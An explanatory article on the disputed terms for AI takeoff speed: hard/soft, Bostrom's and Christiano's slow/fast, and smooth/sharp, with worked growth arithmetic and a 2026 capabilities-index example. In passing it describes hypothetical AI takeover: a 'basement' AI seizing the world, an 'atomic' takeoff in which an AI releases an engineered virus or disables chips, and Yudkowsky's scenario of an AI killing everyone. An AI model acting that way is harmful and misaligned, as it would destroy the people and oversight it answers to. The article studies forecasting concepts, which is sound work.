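# Slow, smooth, exponential or economic: the terms for the speed of AI takeoff

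## What an AI takeoff is, and why its name is disputed

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence that is useful but limited to artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. Forecasters and AI safety researchers usually add an adjective, such as slow or fast, hard or soft, smooth or sharp. The expected speed matters for policy, because a government can plan to legislate between the first alarming systems and the overwhelming ones if it expects ten years between them, but not if it expects two days. Yet the adjectives have no agreed meanings, and for years people have used "slow" for takeoffs that may well finish earlier than "fast" ones.

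Timelines are predictions of how long it will take, from today, to reach a stated level of AI, so short timelines mean it will arrive soon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Brundage (2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes it as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

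The definition of takeoff leaves its start and end vague, and writers choose different points for each, so two forecasters can agree on every event and date and still report takeoffs of different lengths. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this vocabulary developed, lists about a dozen usages. Bostrom measures from the point when a system is roughly human-level to the point when an intellect vastly exceeds all of humanity's combined. Tobias Baumann, who also writes on AI risk, distrusts such thresholds because AI will probably surpass people in some domains and not in others. He would instead measure how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world economy rises.

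### Start, length and shape

An AI takeoff can be drawn on a graph with years from today along the bottom and AI ability up the side. A rising curve crosses two horizontal lines. The first and lower line marks the level at which takeoff starts, which varies by writer, and the upper line marks AI far beyond people.

Suppose that in one world the curve crosses the lower line in year 2 and the upper line in year 8, while in another it crosses them in years 12 and 13. The first takeoff is slower, lasting six years instead of one, but the first world reaches superintelligence five years earlier. When takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate quantities, so a forecaster can expect either a short or a long takeoff whether it starts early or late.

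Shape concerns the path between the crossings. In the first world, where the crossings come at year 2 and year 8, AI could gain a similar amount of ability each year, or it could barely improve for five and a half years and cover the remaining distance in six months. The start and length of the takeoff are the same either way. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one possible cause of such a leap, a single insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence".

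Shape is also the least well defined of these properties, because ability has no natural unit. Stretching or squeezing the vertical scale changes the curve's steepness but not the dates when it crosses the two lines, so the same history can look gradual on one measure and abrupt on another.

### Hard takeoff and FOOM

The oldest pair of adjectives, hard and soft, grew out of an argument about a feedback loop. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design better machines, and the British mathematician concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This famous passage has a mechanism but no clock. A reader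 can't learn from it whether the explosion takes an afternoon or a century, or whether it happens inside one machine or across a whole industry. (Later writers folded the idea into the "technological singularity", a term that AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes as inconsistent and no longer much in use among alignment researchers.)

The term "hard takeoff" describes the loop as fast. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to spread the term, though he called himself "hardly its inventor". In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the idea for weeks on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

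One of them, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, explains why the loop should run fast. He used "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, which is narrower than AI helping with AI research. Let *y* be the AI's ability and *t* the time. A constant outside effort *m*, such as programmers working at a steady pace, raises ability in a straight line, *y* = *m*·*t*. If the AI uses its ability to improve itself, the rate of growth becomes proportional to that ability, d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*. Ability then follows the compound-interest curve *y* = e^(*m*·*t*), as wealth does when bond interest is used to buy more bonds instead of being pocketed.

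Yudkowsky expected real self-improvement to depart from this curve. He thought a chain of such loops, each feeding the next, would either fizzle out, because each improvement would lead to too little further improvement, or "go FOOM". A gradual rise would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

One reader objected that the equation contains no keyhole, since the constant *m* can take any value and no line divides slow growth from fast. That is mathematically correct, but Yudkowsky's case rests on a further claim. He argued in the comments that people would experience only a small part of the range of possible speeds as gradual, so an AI will probably either get stuck or improve too fast to follow. Another reader answered that an AI doesn't start at a random point in that range. Humans do all the early work on it, and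 for a time afterwards it relies on a human economy to build its parts, which limits it to human speeds for at least the first year or decade.

FOOM is a sound effect, not an acronym, and AISafety.info treats it as roughly a synonym of hard takeoff. Yudkowsky gave it a fairly exact meaning, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, of "a fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours, not years or decades, and the result was a system that could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. "Soft" has little meaning of its own, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* suggests reading it as the negation of "hard". On that reading, a takeoff is soft if it is either slow or not local, so the term covers both a thirty-year climb inside one laboratory and superintelligence that spreads through ten thousand firms in a fortnight.

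Readers interpreted "hard" differently from the start. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post took it to mean FOOM *without warning*. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion once an AI could do AI theory, at about the level needed to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. The commenter replied that people might have years or decades of notice before that happened.

### Fast but not local: Hanson's reply

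Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools for building better computer tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing for the first time. Engelbart saw the potential of self-improving tools earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and it takes a large community of builders and users to accumulate the small ones.

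Hanson's doubts were about a *local* explosion, which *Foom Debate, Again* describes as a "small project machine in a basement" that becomes able to take over the world in, say, a weekend. During the debate, he put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent. He thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent. His main evidence was earlier jumps in the growth rate, which he counted as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Such jumps are very rare, and each of the three spread its gains more equally than the one before. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison, since nothing in those cases improved things by redesigning itself.

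Even so, Hanson expected fast growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published some months before the debate, he expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Econlib (2008) cited his estimate that the world economy would double in between a week and a month, compared with roughly fifteen years now. Doubling in fifteen years means growth of a little under 5 percent a year, while doubling every month would multiply output about four thousand times in a year. In a much later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still held this general view, expecting a transition of roughly a decade and then doublings every few months or faster.

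The two men did disagree about speed, but "slow" is an odd word for either side, since both had very fast growth in mind. Yudkowsky held that a self-improving AI "would not be bound to one-month economic doubling times". A lesser invention, such as a series of drugs each worth five IQ points, might, he thought, bring the doubling time down only to about seven years. He set aside the question of whether a self-improving AI would have to cooperate with a society of equals as "a separate topic". A few days into the debate, he complained about the title of one of Hanson's posts and suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" instead.

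People mostly remember what Hanson said about the speed of takeoff and forget what he said about where it would happen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes him as expecting "a gradual affair", with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. This is a fair account of how he thought innovations accumulate, but it is misleading about what he thought they would lead to. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels his view "slow", in quotation marks, but warns that it is inaccurate to say he expected slow growth in AI capabilities.

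The ideas once combined in "hard takeoff" have since separated further. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce big enough leaps for a hard takeoff before recursive self-improvement does, so the term no longer depends on recursive self-improvement, the idea it started from. "Soft" and "hard" also don't exclude each other. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a world in which AI improves gradually, with large effects along the way, until it is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then crosses a threshold and improves rapidly. The entry calls its own title "pretty horrible" and proposes distinguishing the shape of progress before takeoff from the speed of takeoff itself.

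### The 2024 poll

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given "slow" and "fast" technical meanings based on how quickly world output doubles. In the September 2024 post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, asked people to drop both terms because listeners take "slow" to mean "late". Arnold had tried to write the post three years earlier but got stuck choosing between smooth/sharp and hard/soft. This time Arnold failed to get agreement on one replacement beforehand but published anyway, with a poll in the comments where readers could vote for or against each option and add their own.

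The options eventually included exponential/explosive, smooth/sharp, economic/atomic, smooth/lumpy, continuous/discontinuous, soft/hard, long/short, predictable/unpredictable, steep/shallow, and a set of three numbers written x/y/z. Arnold had left fast/slow off the starting list but invited anyone who wanted it to argue for it, and it ended up among the options too.

Smooth/sharp, which Arnold had suggested years before, is about whether AI ability rises steadily or jumps. Exponential/explosive is about whether the doubling time stays constant, as in exponential growth, or keeps shrinking, as in explosive growth. Economic/atomic is about what happens first. In an economic takeoff, AI transforms the economy before any AI could simply take over. In an atomic takeoff, an AI does something physically drastic, such as releasing an engineered virus or disabling every computer chip it doesn't control,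 before the abilities behind the act have much effect on the economy. The commenter who proposed the pair added that "atomic" need not mean nanobots.

Only some of the other entries describe features of the graph. Long/short refers to the distance between the two crossings, and steep/shallow to the slope. Continuous/discontinuous is about whether progress breaks from its past trend. Predictable/unpredictable describes the forecasters as much as the AI. Smooth/lumpy brings back the old dispute about where takeoff happens, since "lumpy AI" is Hanson's phrase for single systems that outcompete a whole collection of specialised services. Soft/hard brings back the entire 2008 bundle of meanings. A commenter who had used the pair in 2012 recalled that the work cited for it then had not invented it and was just "the most formal-looking cite we could find". The x/y/z option replaces adjectives with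 numbers. Its proposer offered 1.5/1/0.5 years as a personal forecast and reported a friend's as 4/2/0.1.

These are not rival names for one thing. A forecaster could hold, without contradiction, that takeoff will be smooth, short, steep, explosive and economic.

One commenter suspected that new words wouldn't help much, because people were confused about the concepts themselves. The commenter pointed out that nobody would call a Friday flight from Los Angeles to New York slower than a drive that began on Monday just because the flight lands later. Another commenter replied with an example in which a friend phones to ask how soon you can be in New York, and you say that the fastest flight gets in at five and the slowest at two. This answer is confusing because your friend wants to know when you can arrive, but "fastest" refers to the speed of the flight. Conversations about AI usually begin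 with "how soon", so "fast" sounds like "soon". The first commenter gave way on the terminology but still thought the concept of takeoff speed mattered, just as time in transit matters to someone carrying an ice cream cake to a party.

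## Slow and fast

"Slow" and "fast" have two technical definitions. Bostrom's measures clock time, starting when AI reaches human level. Christiano's measures growth in the world economy, much of which may come before human-level AI exists.

### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's economy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the end point of takeoff, where AI far exceeds all of humanity combined, strong superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on takeoff speed, lists his three labels. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These labels don't cover a takeoff of three weeks. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test a series of gradually stronger systems. If takeoff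 lasted only days, the outcome would depend much more on the project where it began.

Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expected the effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract investment and the AI would start doing the work itself. He also thought the difficulty was likely to fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he couldn't rule out a slow one.

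Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff would probably be slow. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. He didn't mean that a slow takeoff would last decades.

Christiano focused on the years before superintelligence because he thought the main disagreement was about those years. He and Yudkowsky revisited the essay in a 2021 exchange. The essay predicts that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and that the world will already be changing rapidly when incredibly powerful AI arrives. In the fast takeoff Christiano argued against, growth accelerates from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent "without stopping at 30%/year".

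The same events can therefore get different labels. Suppose world output grows by 10, 20, 25 and 30 percent in four successive years and doubles in the fifth. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. If AI reaches human level at the start of the third year and strong superintelligence at the end of the sixth, the transition takes four years, and Bostrom would call it moderate. If AI instead reaches human level during the fifth year and strong superintelligence two days later, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast, but Christiano would still call it slow because the growth figures are the same.

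### Working the doubling test

Growth compounds, so the test requires multiplying the yearly growth factors. If output grows by 10, 20, 25 and 30 percent over four years, it is multiplied by 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30, or about 2.15, so it has more than doubled before the doubling year begins. Steady growth of about 19 percent a year would be just enough to double output in four years. Four years of 3 percent growth multiply output by only 1.13, so if a doubling year follows immediately, the takeoff is fast.

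| Growth in the four years before output first doubles within a year | Output multiplies by | Christiano's label |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25, 30% | 2.15 | slow |
| 3, 3, 3, 3% | 1.13 | fast |
| 10, 15, 20, 25% | 1.90 | fast |
| 3, 3, 3, 84% | 2.01 | slow |

The test can give odd results near its boundary. A takeoff counts as fast if growth over four years is 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent, even though that is an obvious and steady acceleration. Three ordinary years followed by one of 84 percent growth would be much more abrupt, but that takeoff counts as slow.

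Christiano added in parentheses that an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year doubling, and so on. This addition rules out the case with 84 percent growth, but makes the test much stricter. If growth was 3 percent before the years of 10, 20, 25 and 30 percent, output would multiply by only about 1.91 in the eight years before its first two-year doubling, so that case would fail too. People often mention only the four-year and one-year pair.

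The four years must end before the doubling year begins. Otherwise almost no takeoff would count as fast, because output also doubles over any four-year interval that includes the doubling year, unless it shrinks over the other three years. For instance, three years of 3 percent growth followed by a doubling multiply output by 2.19. One early reader of Christiano's essay missed this condition and thought the test was true by definition in any growing economy.

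AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* states the condition explicitly and applies the general form of the test to history. It searches estimates of world output for times when output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. It finds only two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution doesn't meet the condition, so even it counts as slow by this standard.

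Christiano's definitions give an awkward result if output never doubles within a year. Because he defined "fast" as the negation of "slow", a strict reading applies "fast" to a world economy that grows at 3 percent forever. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls such a world "no takeoff" and suggests growth above roughly 30 percent in a year as the threshold for a takeoff. But an economy that grew by 20 percent every year would never reach that threshold, although it would double every four years and grow sixfold in a decade. "No takeoff" also refers only to the economy, so it could apply even if somebody built superintelligence.

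Yudkowsky's forecast fits the test badly for a related reason. In his exchange with Christiano, he expected growth of about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" and an AI converts the world into paperclips. In this scenario, output doubles within a year only if the AI's consumption of the solar system counts as output. Yudkowsky was willing to count it, and on that basis was confident that no four-year doubling would come first. But he complained that this way of putting the question didn't convey his view.

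AI progress can also fail the test even if it is perfectly steady. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it hardly affects the total until shortly before it overtakes the other part.

Christiano replied in the comments with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1, so the total almost doubled over those four years. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling and make the takeoff slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only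 0.5. The total has then grown only about 50 percent in the previous four years, to 1.5, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, without any jump.

Christiano said in the same comment that he had given fast takeoff a 30 percent chance when he wrote the essay and would now say 40 to 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary, and he put scenarios with a real leap below 10 percent. So a large change in his chance of a "fast" takeoff didn't reflect a growing belief in sudden jumps. (Whether world output is a good measure of takeoff at all is a separate dispute.)

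### Why a slow takeoff can come sooner

Christiano's essay has a section called "Slower takeoff means faster progress". His idea is that in a slow takeoff, useful early AI speeds up the research that leads to later AI.

Suppose AGI needs 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI gives researchers no help until the end, AGI arrives in 20 years. If AI instead becomes useful along the way, research might run at today's pace for 10 years, at double that pace for 3 and at four times that pace for 1. That adds up to 10 + (3 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 20 years' worth of research in 14 years, so AGI arrives six years earlier than in the first case, with more warning signs beforehand.

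More generally, let *s*(*t*) be the speed of research at time *t*, with today's pace as 1, and let *D* be the number of years AGI would take at that pace. AGI arrives at the time *T* when the area under the speed curve, ∫₀ᵀ *s*(*t*) d*t*, equals *D*. If research never falls below today's pace before then and exceeds it for part of that time, *T* is less than *D*.

Francis Rhys Ward's *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* (2022) states the claim in its title, using "gradual" for Christiano's "slow". Ward described the same picture of equal areas, but only "in some very loose sense". Ward argued that, besides helping directly with research, useful AI attracts funding, talent and computing power, and frees people to work on AI as it takes over jobs. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* draws the "slow" curve above the "fast" one at every point.

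The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Ward's original title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines". A commenter objected that one person can consistently expect FOOM next week while another expects a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200, and Ward added the condition about difficulty. The commenter also disliked the phrase "all else being equal" near the top of the post, because it was unclear what should stay equal: total research effort, human research effort, or how people allocate resources.

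Another commenter argued that holding the difficulty fixed wasn't enough and offered a counterexample. Suppose that AI half as difficult as AGI arrives in year 20 in both worlds. In the sudden world, AGI follows at once. In the gradual world, it would arrive in year 30 without help from early AI. Even if that help brings the date forward to year 25, AGI still arrives sooner in the sudden world.

But in this example AGI needs 20 years of unaided research in one world and 30 in the other. If "difficulty" means the total amount of research needed, the two worlds differ in difficulty, so the example doesn't refute Ward's claim. On that definition, though, the claim is close to arithmetic. A third commenter restated it as "for a given difficulty, faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines", which is plainly true but much less surprising. There can also be exceptions. If investment in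 the sudden world is already so high that nobody could usefully spend more, a gradual takeoff would help less.

Yudkowsky rejected the claim that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, and called this phrasing "disingenuous". He said in 2021 that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come *later*, counting from the present. The effects come early only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that date depends on how one thinks intelligence scales. In his version of the graph, the slow line starts rising a little before the fast line peaks, and it peaks later.

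On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra compares fast and slow views of takeoff by supposing that, on both, AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work by 2028. Cotra adds in a footnote that, in reality, people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect that milestone later.

Ward and Yudkowsky make different comparisons. Ward assumes AGI needs a fixed amount of research and asks how the date changes depending on whether early AI helps. Yudkowsky and Cotra compare people who also disagree about how hard the problem is. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is difficult will tend to expect takeoff to be both drawn-out and late. So a listener who hears "slow" as "late" may be right about the speaker's forecast, even though the word doesn't mean that.

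Slow takeoff and long timelines are consistent for the same reason. If AGI needs 60 years of research instead of 20, and every stage in the earlier example lasts three times as long, AGI arrives in 42 years rather than 60, which is still late by most people's standards. Sudden takeoff and short timelines are also consistent. According to Ward, explosive growth might need only a low level of ability, so that AI reaches that level before it is useful enough to change the economy. If AGI needs only three more years of research, it can arrive in three years without any help from earlier AI.

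A gradual takeoff may not be possible on so short a schedule. One reader of Ward's post applied Christiano's ratio of four to US output, which had last doubled over the 23 years to 2021, and calculated that about eight years would have to pass before output could double in less than a year. By this calculation, anyone who expects the explosion sooner must expect it to be fast.

### Arnold's complaint

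Arnold's first objection to the word "slow" is that people misunderstand it. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Arnold admitted to having long thought "slow takeoff" meant roughly what people now call long timelines. Christiano happened to expect both longer timelines and a smoother takeoff, so his use of the term did little to distinguish the two ideas. Arnold weakly expected smooth takeoffs to arrive earlier on average, for the reason Ward gives. One commenter disagreed, arguing that small improvements might not start to compound until a late stage.

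Some commenters defended "fast" as the right word for a steep slope. One imagined transporting an ice cream cake by a train that is faster than driving but arrives at five o'clock, while the drive would get you there at two. You would take the train to keep the cake from melting. For AI, the time in transit corresponds to the time governments have to respond once takeoff begins. The analogy supports Bostrom's usage well, since he measured how long takeoff lasts. It supports Christiano's less well, because his definition depends on the order of two economic doublings, and a takeoff can count as "slow" even if its last stage takes two days.

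The same commenter suspected that people are confused about the concept, not just the word, and there is some evidence for this. One person asked Arnold whether "takeoff" was supposed to start from now or from a specific event that had already happened. Ward's post was meant to clear up this confusion, but Ward still apologised for using "long timelines" in two senses: long by most people's standards, and longer than in the alternative scenario. A better adjective wouldn't have prevented either problem, though "slow" adds confusion of its own.

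"Slow" can mislead people about how much time they will have to adjust, as well as about dates. In 2018 a reader objected to Christiano that "slow takeoff" suggested the kind of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades or even centuries, and society has had plenty of time to get used to them. Christiano was describing a few years of very rapid change, and he thought people could easily fail to cope unless they prepared in advance. Cotra likewise writes that even a "slow" takeoff would lead from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years.

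A commenter on Arnold's post recalled that the term had been reassuring when people dismissed FOOM as silly science fiction and called Christiano's slow takeoff much more sensible. By the commenter's account, Christiano had compared it to the Industrial Revolution running a hundred times faster, which would compress about 150 years into a year and a half. Another commenter thought Christiano had expected more like five to ten years, but even that would leave little time for legislation.

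Arnold also argued that the confusion would spread beyond LessWrong. Policymakers just starting to pay attention to AI would hear "slow", confuse smoothness with timelines, and plan for the wrong situation. People outside LessWrong do use the term. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says just "slow takeoff", and adds "continuous" on the assumption that this is probably what he means. So even readers who know the debate well have had to guess at his meaning, though this doesn't show that the term has misled any government.

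Arnold offered to bet that the term would have real-world consequences. One commenter was willing to take the other side, depending on the terms, and would certainly have bet against a US president using "slow takeoff" in a speech to describe where AI was heading. Arnold was thinking of a less visible harm, in which a policy adviser reads a report that uses the term, or one by somebody whom an earlier report had confused, and then briefs the president or another major decision-maker. The commenter refused to count a chain of confused conversations and said the mistake would have to appear at least in an official report signed by the president's office, or in something with the force of law, such as an executive order. The two didn't agree on terms. The harm Arnold predicted is plausible, but it would rarely leave the kind of evidence the commenter wanted.

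Arnold's last premise was that better words were available. Arnold thought smooth/sharp and hard/soft were both easier to understand, and that people who knew the technical meanings of "slow" and "fast" would easily work out the new terms. Arnold found continuous/discontinuous acceptable but thought it had too many syllables to catch on. One commenter objected that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" still suggest, like "slow takeoff", that progress would be steady enough for ordinary people to follow events and stay in control.

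## Smooth and sharp

A takeoff is smooth if AI ability rises through many small advances, and sharp if one or a few big advances account for most of the rise. A reader commenting on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* wrote that progress will be smooth if it comes from many small innovations or from steadily adding computing power. The reader said it will be jumpy if it depends on a few big innovations, or on abilities that appear abruptly once systems reach a certain size.

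Recursive self-improvement is compatible with either a smooth or a sharp takeoff. Arnold sketched six possible worlds in the same discussion. In one, AI climbs smoothly to superintelligence through a mixture of scaling, better algorithms and self-improvement. In another, the curve looks smooth until AI starts improving itself, and then changes shape dramatically. In a third, there is nothing like today's steady progress, and self-improvement begins suddenly and reaches superintelligence in days or months.

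### Four near-synonyms

People often use "continuous", "gradual" or "predictable" in place of "smooth", and contrast "smooth" with "lumpy" as well as "sharp". These other words don't always match the distinction between smooth and sharp.

In mathematics, a function is continuous if its value changes as little as you like over a short enough interval. Suppose AI ability stays at 10 for years, climbs in a straight line to 1,000 over four hours, and then stays there. This function is continuous, since ability rises by less than 0.1 in any one second, but hardly anyone would call it a smooth takeoff. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, some people objected to "continuous" for this reason and preferred "gradual" or "incremental".

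The mathematical definition can also count smooth progress as discontinuous. Companies release models on particular dates, so a graph of the best available model's performance rises in steps and is discontinuous at each one. If the steps are small and frequent, the progress is still smooth in the ordinary sense.

"Gradual" and "sudden" describe how large the rise is relative to the time people have to get used to it. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of GANs, a kind of neural network that can generate images. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each paper improved slightly on the last and used more computing power, so progress was smooth, but four years is a short time for such a large change. Progress can also be gradual without being smooth. If AI made one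 big leap every decade for a century, progress would be jagged, but people would have ten years to adjust after each leap.

"Lumpy" describes how ability is spread among projects. Progress would be smooth and lumpy if one laboratory pulled far ahead of the rest through hundreds of small improvements that it kept secret. It would be sharp but not lumpy if a researcher published a trick that doubled every system's ability overnight and all the laboratories adopted it the same week. Barnett uses the rifle to make a similar point, that a huge gap in power doesn't require a jump in the technology behind it. Western European nations used their technology to conquer much of the world, although rifles only became slightly more accurate each decade.

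Predictability is different from smoothness because it depends on what forecasters know. A company might make improvements worth one point each, completing three one year, twenty the next and five the year after. Every step is small, but nobody could have forecast the total. The reader who listed the causes of smooth and jumpy progress made the same point, that smooth progress may not follow a predictable trend if the rate of innovation varies a lot. A sharp advance can also be predictable. If a company announced years ahead that it would open a data centre a hundred times larger than any other, AI ability might leap on the opening day, as everyone expected.

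*Takeoff*, a chapter section in an online AI safety textbook, distinguishes speed from continuity and illustrates slow and fast takeoffs both with and without jumps. But it confuses a takeoff's shape with its predictability by describing continuity as a measure of "surprise". By that standard, the leap at the data centre would be continuous because nobody was surprised.

The data centre also raises the question of what ability is plotted against. Ability might rise smoothly with computing power and still jump over time, because somebody adds a great deal of computing power at once. The textbook describes a related case called a hardware overhang, in which enough chips for many powerful AI systems exist before the software does. Once the software exists, many such systems can start running almost immediately. The same reader therefore listed "tunability" separately from smoothness. Tunability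 is whether developers could build models at every level of ability in between, whether or not anyone does.

### Measuring a jump in years

Katja Grace's AI Impacts page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a way to measure sharpness. A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from extrapolating past progress. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

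Suppose scores on a test have risen by 10 points a year and the trend predicts 200 today. If a new system scores 250, the discontinuity is (250 − 200) / 10 = 5 years. More generally, if the trend rises by *r* points a year and predicts a score of *f* on the day a system scores *S*, the discontinuity is (*S* − *f*)/*r* years.

Grace's example is computer chess, where one advance in 2007 represented a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified around five when Grace wrote the page, and knew of several other likely cases. This count leaves out measures that start from zero, because even a trivial change, such as a factory making the first scooter of a new brand, would count as infinitely many years of past progress.

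Whether progress looks smooth or sharp depends on how you measure it. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all conditions, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. When such cars become common, a graph of bicycle safety could jump even if their driving ability had improved steadily for decades. Yudkowsky complained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once you know what to graph. One reader of that essay gave the example of Go. The strength of DeepMind's Go programs might well form a continuous line if you measured it only inside the company's London headquarters between 2014 and 2018, but to everyone outside, progress came as a few isolated shocks after half a century of research.

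Barnett defined "continuous takeoff" by reversing Grace's idea: AI development is continuous if it roughly follows the path expected from extrapolating past progress. Barnett preferred "continuous" to "slow" and "soft" because the number of years between AGI and superintelligence seemed less important than whether a single project would break the trend.

Barnett's definition allows for recursive self-improvement. By the time anyone builds a machine smarter than every human, somebody will already have built one nearly as smart, so the new machine's advantage over people and their existing machines should be modest. Grace was less sure that the terms could settle the question. A self-improvement loop wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. But if growth became fast enough soon enough, it would look much like a discontinuity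 to people living through it.

The main weakness of both definitions is that somebody has to decide which past to extrapolate. Grace says that AI Impacts uses judgment for this, and Barnett admits that the definition of "continuous" has a problem if history is a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. Technology progressed much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone who extrapolated from the eighteenth would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth.

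The error can be large. Suppose output grows by 0.5 percent a year for one century and 1.5 percent a year for the next. In the second century, output multiplies by about 4.4, which would have taken almost 300 years at the old rate. The economy ends up about 200 years ahead of its old trend, although output never grew by more than 1.5 percent in a year and no single invention caused a leap.

This history isn't continuous by Barnett's definition, because it departs enormously from the extrapolated path, but it contains no discontinuity by Grace's, which looks for a particular advance. A forecaster who had studied the previous ten thousand years rather than the last hundred might have expected growth to speed up again, and then the history would count as continuous by Barnett's definition too.

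In such a case the trend line bends instead of jumping. "Sharp" could describe either a sudden jump or a sudden bend, but the two require different forecasts. After a jump, progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, while after a bend the rate itself is different, so the old forecast is nearly right at first and gets worse every year.

### The 2026 models

Recent AI models are a test case for these terms. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year.

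Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter gave it a score of 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models up to June gives a score of 167.9 for the release date, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above trend. The trend rises 14.2 points a year, which puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead. At that pace, the best score would have reached 174 around the middle of April 2027.

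| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Trend on that date | Ahead of trend by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.6 points, or about 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.5 points, or about 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September | 169 | about 165.4 | 3.6 points, or about 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 6.1 points, or about 5 months |

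(The first two models helped to determine the line, so it isn't surprising that they are close to it.)

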